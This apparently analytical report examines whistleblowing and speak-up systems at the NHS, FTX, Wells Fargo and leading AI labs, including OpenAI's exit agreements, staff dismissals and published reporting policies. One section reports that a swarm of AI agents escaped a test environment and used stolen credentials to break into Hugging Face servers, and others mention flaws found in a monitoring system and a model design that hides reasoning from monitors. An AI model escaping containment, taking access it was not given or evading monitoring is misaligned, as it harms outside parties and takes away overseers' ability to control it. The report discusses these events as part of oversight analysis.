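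The survey also asked separately whether staff felt safe to raise a concern and whether they thought their organisation would act on it.

| | Feel safe raising it | Expect action |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The gap of about 15 percentage points fits the finding from US federal surveys that the belief that reporting is futile deters more people than fear does. A guardian can pass on a nurse's concern about staffing, but only the hospital's managers can hire more nurses.

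The guardians' own figures look better. Among workers who gave feedback, 74% said they would speak up again. But feedback came from only 29% of cases, and people with a bad experience may have been less willing to give it. Workers reported harm for speaking up in 2.6% of cases, far below the rates in surveys of whistleblowers. A guardian's record may miss harm that comes later, such as a poor appraisal six months after the conversation. For temporary workers, the harm can be as simple as getting fewer shifts. About 60% of those who took part in a review by the office felt they had no voice in the NHS.

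The government decided to close the National Guardian's Office by the end of June 2026, after a review of patient safety by Penny Dash. In *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England, which oversees the health service, plans to support the guardians itself from 1 July and to give hospitals and other providers more responsibility for their own arrangements. The standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires guardians. Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. They made that prediction before the change, but staff do lose a national office separate from NHS England, where a nurse could turn if her complaint reflected badly on national policy.

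### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he wanted to make a fortune to give it away. It collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud for diverting billions of dollars of customers' money to his hedge fund and his own purchases. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), written for the bankruptcy court, reviews the investigations into the company.

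FTX paid a total of $25 million to settle complaints from seven whistleblowers before it collapsed, according to DL News' *FTX paid $25m to whistleblowers before bankruptcy*. Some other outlets count six. Their allegations included market manipulation, insider trading and the mixing of customers' money with the company's. The last allegation was close to the centre of the fraud, so at least one person inside or close to the company had raised a version of it with FTX before customers lost their money.

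One whistleblower, an executive at the group's American exchange, FTX.US, wrote to Bankman-Fried, the engineer Nishad Singh and the company lawyer Dan Friedberg that the group had misled regulators and investors. According to CryptoPotato, Friedberg replied that the executive should not have written the letter. Investigators later examined the conduct of all three recipients. Reporting to the top of a company is sensible when a middle manager is the problem, but here it warned the people who had most to lose from an investigation.

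According to Cryptonewz's *FTX Group Paid $25 Million In Settlement To Whistleblowers Before Collapse*, FTX apparently kept no record of employee complaints, and investigators found its settlements with whistleblowers by going through severance payments. An outsider who asked for the number of complaints would therefore have found none, even though the company had spent an average of about $3.6 million settling each of seven complaints.

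The FTX whistleblowers objected, and the company paid them. Their cases don't show why colleagues who noticed the same problems said nothing. Those colleagues may have believed in the cause, feared for their jobs or hoped to become rich. FTX is an obvious place to look for misconduct that people excused because they believed in the mission. The group made over 1,200 charitable donations, according to the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*, and more than 50 non-profit organisations have since returned about $70 million. An employee who believed in the giving might have been readier to excuse how the company raised the money.

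### Faults that recur

At FTX and Boeing, a report could reach the person it accused or someone close to them. Wells Fargo had a less obvious version of this fault. Even independent investigators are not enough if the person responsible for the cause of the misconduct also chooses the remedy. The bank's investigators seem to have worked independently and, in the directors' view, without pressure to drop cases. But Tolstedt's division set the sales targets that drove the misconduct and made most decisions about changing them. In 2012 an internal project team advised her leadership group to stop raising sales targets and to abolish those for referrals by tellers. The division lowered its overall targets slightly for 2013 but kept the referral targets. Wells Fargo did not abolish product sales goals in its branches until September 2016, 12 years after its investigators had first suggested considering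 it.

Managers at Wells Fargo also treated a large number of cases as normal. Patricia Callahan, a senior executive, knew that the bank dismissed about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, but did not think this was a disaster for a division of that size. Dismissal rates are useful for comparing companies, but they can make a serious problem look small. A thousand dismissals for the same offence, year after year, suggest that the job encourages it. Boeing and FTX lost information earlier in the process, because concerns went unrecorded and nobody could look for a trend in them.

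Lack of feedback is clearest at Boeing, and it may also help explain why NHS staff are more likely to feel safe raising concerns than to expect action on them. An employee who hears nothing after a report can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored it. A company that investigates well but never tells anyone the result will therefore discourage the next report almost as much as one that does nothing. Feedback alone won't lead NHS staff to expect action, though, if they are right that managers don't act.

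FTX could settle a whistleblower's claim without correcting the misconduct, even if the settlement was fair compensation for a lost job. The payments were small compared with the billions at stake, but the average settlement was nearly five times the roughly $760,000 that, on Dey and colleagues' figures, a successful whistleblower could expect under the False Claims Act. A company with enough to hide can outbid a public reward, so rewards alone would not have solved this problem. An independent director who had to approve every payment to a departing employee with a complaint would at least have learned that there were seven of them.

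## Dismissals and silence agreements at AI companies

FTX paid staff who had complained, whereas OpenAI used money its staff had already earned to discourage them from criticising it after they left. OpenAI's practice became public in May 2024. Since then, staff at several leading AI companies have argued with their employers over what they may disclose and to whom. The public record of these disputes consists largely of each side's statements.

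### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI pays staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. The equity "vests", or becomes theirs, over several years. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Those who refused stood to lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed.

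A duty of confidentiality covers information that is not public, but a non-disparagement promise also covers opinions about public information. A former employee could break such a promise by calling a published safety test inadequate.

Resigning normally frees people from the threat of dismissal, but under OpenAI's agreement, former employees who criticised the company could lose their vested equity. An engineer who left with equity worth $1 million could lose all of it.

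Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the clause could still have had an effect. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a manager whose threat works never has to carry it out.

Altman also apologised and said that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

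Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a silence agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In August he told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He also said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His willingness to give up so much money is good evidence that he was sincere, but he was one person describing an employer he had lost confidence in.

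On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They accepted that companies had to protect trade secrets, but asked them not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

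They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

OpenAI employees had been concerned about the schedule for GPT-4 Omni, which the company released in May 2024. According to Press Herald (2024), OpenAI sped through safety testing to meet the release date, undermining a pledge it had made to the White House in July 2023. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Breaking a voluntary pledge is not usually a crime. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that five senators nevertheless demanded information about the company's safety commitments on 22 July. Soon afterwards, Senator Charles Grassley pressed OpenAI to show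 that it was not silencing its staff.

OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that spring over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security, and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* adds another possible motive, which is that Aschenbrenner was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman. The alleged leak, the security complaint, the power struggle or some combination of them could explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

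### Misconduct, danger and contact with evaluators

These people disclosed different kinds of information, though politicians and journalists call many of them whistleblowers. A misconduct report is an allegation that somebody broke a law, a rule or a promise. A risk warning is a claim that something dangerous may happen even if everyone follows the rules. Staff also share information with evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or audit a company's safety work, and may do so without making a complaint.

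| | What the person claims | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct report | Somebody broke a rule or promise | Compare what happened with the rule |
| Risk warning | Harm is likely unless something changes | Examine the technical argument |
| Contact with an evaluator | Often nothing | Compare what the person shared with what the company allowed |

A test of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India is a clear example of misconduct. In 2022 Microsoft used GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine there before OpenAI's safety board had given the required approval. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, recounted the episode in a letter to Altman. Microsoft at first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee disclosed it.

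Risk warnings are much harder to settle, because two honest engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The number of warnings is therefore an even poorer guide to misconduct than the number of reports.

The categories can also overlap. If a company has promised to monitor its models during tests, an engineer who warns that the monitoring is inadequate is also reporting a broken promise. An employee who shows an evaluator evidence of a cover-up is reporting misconduct externally. Staff who answer an evaluator's technical questions are not reporting misconduct, but the evaluator may use their answers to discover a problem nobody had reported.

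### Three departures before October 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led the team that sets rules for how people may use its products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denied the accusation. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Evidence that she had objected to the plan would not show whether the accusation was true.

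In June a former engineer sued xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. A lawsuit can reveal more than public statements, because a court can order both sides to produce documents and can hear witnesses under oath. But the parties may settle before much of that evidence becomes public.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September and issued a public warning. Giving up a well-paid job is a sign of conviction, as it was for Kokotajlo. But people who resign lose access to the company's systems and meetings, so their warnings become out of date unless colleagues who stayed are willing to speak too.

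### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most contested dismissals followed a serious failure in its testing. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were after information they needed for a task. OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

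OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. It gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, access for six days, and critics complained that METR had too little time and access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). On 10 August, a group of Democrats in Congress complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*). METR and OpenAI each published an account on 26 August.

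METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR examined an older version and found vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had fixed those affecting the system in use, but that METR had not checked this. OpenAI was therefore working closely with outside safety groups that summer, and some of its staff had to talk to them.

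Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cited the *New York Times*. If the account is accurate, fear did not stop the employees from reporting the problem, and their warning failed because executives put speed first.

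### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same day that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

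The internal investigation reportedly began after The Information reported on 1 September that the design of Astra, then a new OpenAI model, raised security concerns. The design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report.

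Astra's design matters for safety because many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. All three researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability, which they called monitorability.

In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. The company considered Signal unapproved for this purpose but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. This account comes from the *Journal*'s reporting, and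 OpenAI's public statement did not mention Signal.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source for The Information's article and wrote that the article had damaged their work. They had been seeking an agreement between companies to limit models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. They also said none of them had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

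Each researcher gave a different reason for the dismissal. These explanations come from the letter, the researchers' social media posts, and the accounts in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, and Koch.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
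| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak says that he received his reason only verbally. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

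OpenAI responded on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, or say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

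Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and gave the handling of information as its reason. They disagree about whether the three broke a rule. Even the researchers' denials leave some room for an honest disagreement. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, but his managers may have had a stricter view of what counted as sensitive. The letter describes the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear. If the rules were changing from week to week, Korbak could have broken one while trying to comply.

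Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November.

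The three may not count as whistleblowers, because in their letter they do not claim to have reported misconduct by OpenAI before they were dismissed. They had, however, openly disagreed with colleagues about monitorability, which is a form of risk warning, and two of them had regular contact with outside groups. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, wrote on social media that no law he knew of protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that probably none should. Nolan quotes him as adding that this doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

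### The company's interest in secrecy

In November, researchers at Google DeepMind called for release from confidentiality terms. That goes further than ending non-disparagement promises, which mainly protect a company's reputation, because confidentiality can also protect information that would be dangerous or very damaging to reveal.

An AI company may spend billions of dollars developing a model, and a short description of a new design could save a competitor months of work. Some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned its infrastructure's architecture, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. A foreign government or criminal group could use such details to plan an attack. The company also has reason to worry about its own staff. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by executives, and the engineer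 has pleaded not guilty.

Secrecy can also help safety. If METR had published the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring before the company fixed them, people could have used the report to avoid detection. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and managers may give them less if they expect staff to disclose whatever they like.

Disappearing messages make these concerns worse because they erase the record that could show whether an employee shared a secret, though they are a common privacy setting and don't prove wrongdoing. A bank would not normally let its traders use them to discuss deals with outsiders. OpenAI could reasonably want a similar rule for discussions of its model designs, but it would need to announce the rule beforehand.

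The hardest cases arise when the same fact is both a trade secret and a safety problem. Astra's reported design was commercially valuable because it improved performance, but worrying because it hid the model's reasoning. An employee could hardly explain the danger to an outsider without revealing something about the design. The company could let a few approved evaluators see the design under a confidentiality agreement. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman publicly said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

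Koch and his two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers and are critics of OpenAI, argue that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Their argument overlooks the difference between information a company decides to share and information an employee shares on his own judgment. But the criticism is fair if staff had no practical way to tell the two apart.

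### Retaliation or discipline

To judge a dismissal like this, an outsider would need to know what the rule was, what the employee did, and how the company treated others who did the same. These facts are hard to obtain because OpenAI can't describe a leaked design in detail without spreading it further, and it may have legal reasons to say little about former employees. The researchers can't publish their work messages to defend themselves without risking another accusation. Silence from either side is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

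A company can retaliate against an employee who did break a rule. Managers may ignore a common offence for years and then enforce the rule against someone who has annoyed them. Aschenbrenner makes roughly this accusation about his own dismissal in 2024. A company can also dismiss an innocent employee without retaliating, since a security team anxious about leaks can make an honest mistake.

Safety researchers are also more likely than most staff to be suspected of this offence, even at a company that has nothing against them. Suppose 100 employees are in regular contact with outside safety groups, and 60 of them have criticised the company's safety work. If the company dismisses five of the 100 for careless disclosures, without considering their opinions, about three will be critics. To the public, those three dismissals would look the same as retaliation.

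Comparing the three with colleagues who broke the same rule would help, but it might not be conclusive. Suppose OpenAI's records showed that 40 employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders, and that half of them had raised safety concerns. If the company dismissed three of the 40 at random, all three would be critics about 12% of the time. Dismissing three critics would therefore look suspicious, but it could still be chance. An investigator would also need the emails in which managers discussed whom to investigate and why.

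An independent investigator with access to both the messages and the managers' reasons could make much more progress than the press or Congress has, and could publish a conclusion about the rule and its enforcement without describing the design itself. Until someone does this, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether OpenAI punished the three for their views on safety.

### Why colleagues may fall silent either way

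Employees who stay have to decide what to say long before anyone resolves the dispute. Wang wrote that the message to them was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three researchers said in their letter that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The dismissals could plausibly deter other employees from speaking even if OpenAI acted fairly. Suppose a safety researcher weighs whether to speak to an evaluator the way the purchasing clerk weighed whether to report. She speaks if she thinks the risk of punishment is below about 27%. Before the dismissals, she puts it at 10%. Afterwards, she thinks it equally likely that the company punished her colleagues for their views and that it enforced a rule. She puts her own risk at 60% in the first case and 10% in the second, which averages 35%, so she says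 nothing.

Now suppose she is certain that her colleagues broke a rule but does not know which one. She might think she has a 30% chance of breaking it by accident, and she would again stay silent. The company's motive does not affect her decision here. A written rule would help if it told her whom she may talk to, through which apps, and about what. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear guidance of this kind, which would also make it easier for the company to justify disciplining people who ignore it.

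Discipline is meant to deter some disclosures. The public loses nothing it needs if OpenAI staff stop sending model designs to friends on Signal. But discipline does harm if staff can't tell what they are allowed to say, and so also stop answering an evaluator's legitimate questions or telling a manager that a test is unsafe.

Nobody has published a measurement of whether the dismissals have silenced other employees at OpenAI. The claims that they have come from people it dismissed, and surveys of other workplaces provide little direct evidence that punishing one person silences others. Open dissent was common at OpenAI before the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which took up a term Wang had coined. If far fewer would sign a similar petition now, that would suggest fear, though they might also have changed their minds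 or think that OpenAI had already acted on their concerns. By late October the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter.

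## Internal channels at AI labs

Staff who are unsure what they may tell outsiders can still raise a concern inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies for their internal channels, while most other AI labs publish only parts of theirs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" separately. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and takes the findings to HR and a manager, who decide the outcome.

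A safety concern gets a review instead of a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may refer the concern to senior executives or a board committee, and they tell the employee when the review is over. This suits honest disagreements about risk, since a company can't treat every disputed launch as an offence. But if an engineer thinks executives are ignoring a danger, the review may establish only that the right executives considered it.

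The policy is also relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, because it lists using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information without authorisation as misconduct. OpenAI had therefore put both rules in writing more than eight months before the dismissals, though it did not say which apps it meant. In the policy, OpenAI promises not to punish staff for reporting to outside authorities such as regulators and Congress, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among them. In the post announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that staff may reveal trade secrets only in disclosures that the law protects, and gives national security as a reason.

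The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports lab staff, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on an earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts eight as at least partly met. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no measures of whether the system works, and little evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives.

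Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the dangers of its models. An unpublished internal policy covers other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through a NAVEX system. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that executive. Anthropic has since added a way for staff to ask informally whether something would be a breach. Its *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

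Most of what is known about the other labs' rules comes from their answers to surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute published the answers in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table combines these answers with the public documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
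| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety commitments | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct | None |
| Who may report | Staff and contractors | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, partners and suppliers | Staff | Not public |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned for AI risks | Yes, but with no stated technical protection |
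| Promised replies | Two business days, then 30 days | No deadline found | 7, 30 and 90 days | Not public | No deadline |
| Route to the board | Compliance team may refer a concern | None found | Staff can report to a board member | Not public | None listed |

Google DeepMind said its staff may take a report higher in the company, or to a regulator, if the company misses a deadline. This is the most generous promise in the table, but outsiders can't check it against the policy, which is internal. Meta is still writing its rules for reports of catastrophic risk. Those reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, some of whom may have approved the decision being reported. xAI said in 2025 that its policy covered violations of the law, which would leave out most risk warnings. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

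The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among the large companies that publish whistleblowing statistics every year, but does not rate its policy. Microsoft's company-wide figures would show little about its AI teams unless the company reported those teams separately.

### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 AI companies on the documents that explain how they will control catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Speak-up culture is part of the governance score, which had a median of 20%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would reach 75%, so the labs could improve considerably by adopting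 one another's practices.

Stelling and colleagues gave credit for a commitment if it was in the company's framework, without judging its quality or whether the company kept it. A company with a good reporting system could score badly if it described the system only in a personnel policy.

For the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, staff scored the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn partly from the European Union's whistleblowing directive and partly from concerns specific to AI. They used public documents and survey answers, and gave 0 where they had no information, so a low score can mean either a poor policy or an undisclosed one. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, averaged 0.5 or less.

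The order of the top three means little. OpenAI scored 0 for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although its policy describes such exchanges. Full marks on this item would raise its average to about 5.6. Google scored 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months, although it told the institute that it did both. Full marks on both items would put Google first, at about 6.3. The institute may have discounted answers it could not check. AIWI helped the institute with this part of the index, so the index doesn't independently confirm AIWI's criticisms.

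A company's conduct can differ greatly from its documents. Meta scores only a point below Anthropic, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Future of Life Institute assesses such conduct separately, as part of each company's culture and record, and a panel of experts used that assessment in grading the company's governance. The evidence for the index ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's dismissals.

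A staff survey would be more direct evidence of what happens in practice. The institute's standard for a good record includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### Surveys of lab staff

AIWI, a whistleblowing group founded by Karl Koch, has surveyed employees of the leading labs. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch report that every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or say how AIWI found them, and what the result shows about other employees depends heavily on both. If 10 randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence, up to about a quarter of their colleagues could still be confident. If 100 did, the limit would be about 3%. Neither calculation holds if the respondents volunteered,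 because people who distrust the authorities may be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions.

The result also concerns trust in government rather than in the labs' own channels. AIWI's evidence on those channels comes from interviews with current and former staff. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's system, and quotes one insider who felt poorly informed about the procedures. If many staff don't know how the channel works, a low report count may partly reflect poor publicity, which a company can fix cheaply.

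A newer AIWI survey, designed with Coventry University, covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to check that respondents work at a lab through its recruitment routes and questions that only insiders could answer. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI's invitation gives no sample size or results, and the sample will again consist of volunteers. AIWI also promises in the invitation to collect no metadata but later says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that might deter nervous employees from taking part.

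AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most people report internally first (AIWI puts the share at 75% among successful SEC cases), so internal reporters would make up most victims of retaliation even if both routes were equally risky. Internal reporting may still be riskier, because an employer can't punish someone for an external report it doesn't know about.

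### How labs differ from ordinary firms

Most of the differences between AI labs and other employers would make staff less likely to report a given problem, though nobody has measured by how much.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Losing that job would mean forgoing at least $245,000 in equity for each year out of work. By comparison, Dey and colleagues calculated that the expected reward for whistleblowers under the False Claims Act was only about $140,000 in total. Call and colleagues found a link between stock options and silence, which is therefore a greater worry at labs than at most companies.

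Few companies train the most advanced models, so a bad reference from one could close off much of the field. Many False Claims Act whistleblowers recovered their careers, but they could often look for work across a much larger industry. Foreign staff have another reason to stay quiet, since Ganz and Koch warn that losing a job can also mean losing a visa. A researcher whom rival labs are eager to hire is in a much better position, but can leave instead of reporting. The company may therefore hear nothing from either the staff who fear losing their jobs or those who can easily find new ones.

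Anonymity also gives less protection at a lab, because the most serious technical concerns are likely to be known to the fewest people. If only four engineers know that a safety test failed, a report about it must have come from one of them, however secure the web form is. An ordinary hotline report is more likely to concern a rude manager or a misused expense account, which dozens of people may have noticed.

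Belief in the mission could increase or reduce reporting. The petition at OpenAI suggests that many staff are willing to object on safety grounds, but the same people may excuse a broken safety promise because they think a less careful rival would otherwise win. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it "with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning". This is sensible advice for ordinary disagreements, but people who commit misconduct for the sake of the mission usually have good intentions, so the question could lead a witness to excuse the misconduct.

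Many of the dangers that worry lab staff don't involve breaking the law. Witnesses in other workplaces worry about lacking proof, and harm that has not happened yet is even harder to prove. A substantiation rate also means little for warnings that a model might become dangerous, because an investigator can confirm that a test took place but not that a disaster would have followed. Safety researchers, however, raise risks as a normal part of their jobs, so they can speak up without making an accusation. Ganz and Koch note that some US states do not consistently protect such speech. Warnings raised this way also rarely enter a hotline log, so a lab's report count may miss most of its internal warnings.

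An absence of outside complaints is also less reassuring at an AI lab than at a bank. Labs keep model designs secret for security reasons, so staff whose internal reports lead to no action may be unable to explain the problem to outsiders without revealing a model's design.

### Two safety reports a year

Even if labs published their report counts, the numbers would be too small to show much about safety. At 1.5 reports per 100 employees, slightly below NAVEX's latest median, a lab with 3,000 staff would receive 45 a year. If 5% of them concerned AI safety, the lab would receive about two safety reports a year.

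| Average safety reports per year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of a year with two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (half of witnesses fall silent) | 32% | 90% |
| 2.25 (normal year) | 11% | 61% |
| 4.5 (problems double) | 1% | 17% |

These figures assume that reports arrive independently. If the number of problems doubled and staff were just as willing to report, the lab would still receive two or fewer safety reports in about one year out of six. To detect the doubling reliably, a board would need roughly ten years of records from before it and ten from after. A lab where nothing had changed would have a year with no reports about once every nine or ten years. Such a year is about three times as likely if half of the witnesses have stopped reporting, so it should worry a director a little.

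The true numbers could be even smaller. At the rate Stubben and Welch found for computing companies, the lab would receive 17 reports a year, and fewer than one would concern safety. Publishing such small numbers could also reveal who made a report. If a lab announced that it had upheld one complaint about model testing, the testing team might guess who had made it. Publishing totals across several years or labs would be safer.

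With only two safety reports a year, the board can read both in full and ask what the company did in response. Counting reports becomes useful only when there are too many to read.

A survey of all staff would produce better statistics. Suppose the lab used hard garbling, flipping a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes", and 10% of its 3,000 staff wanted to say that they had kept quiet about a safety problem. If everyone took part, the random flips would add a standard error of less than one percentage point to the estimated share. For a team of ten, the error would be about 15 points. So the lab could learn how common silence was across the company, but not which small team had the problem.

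### Evaluators inside the lab

Outside evaluators who work on site at a lab could hear concerns that staff would not put in a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a lab's systems, documents and staff similar to what its employees have, usually in the lab's offices. Regulators already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

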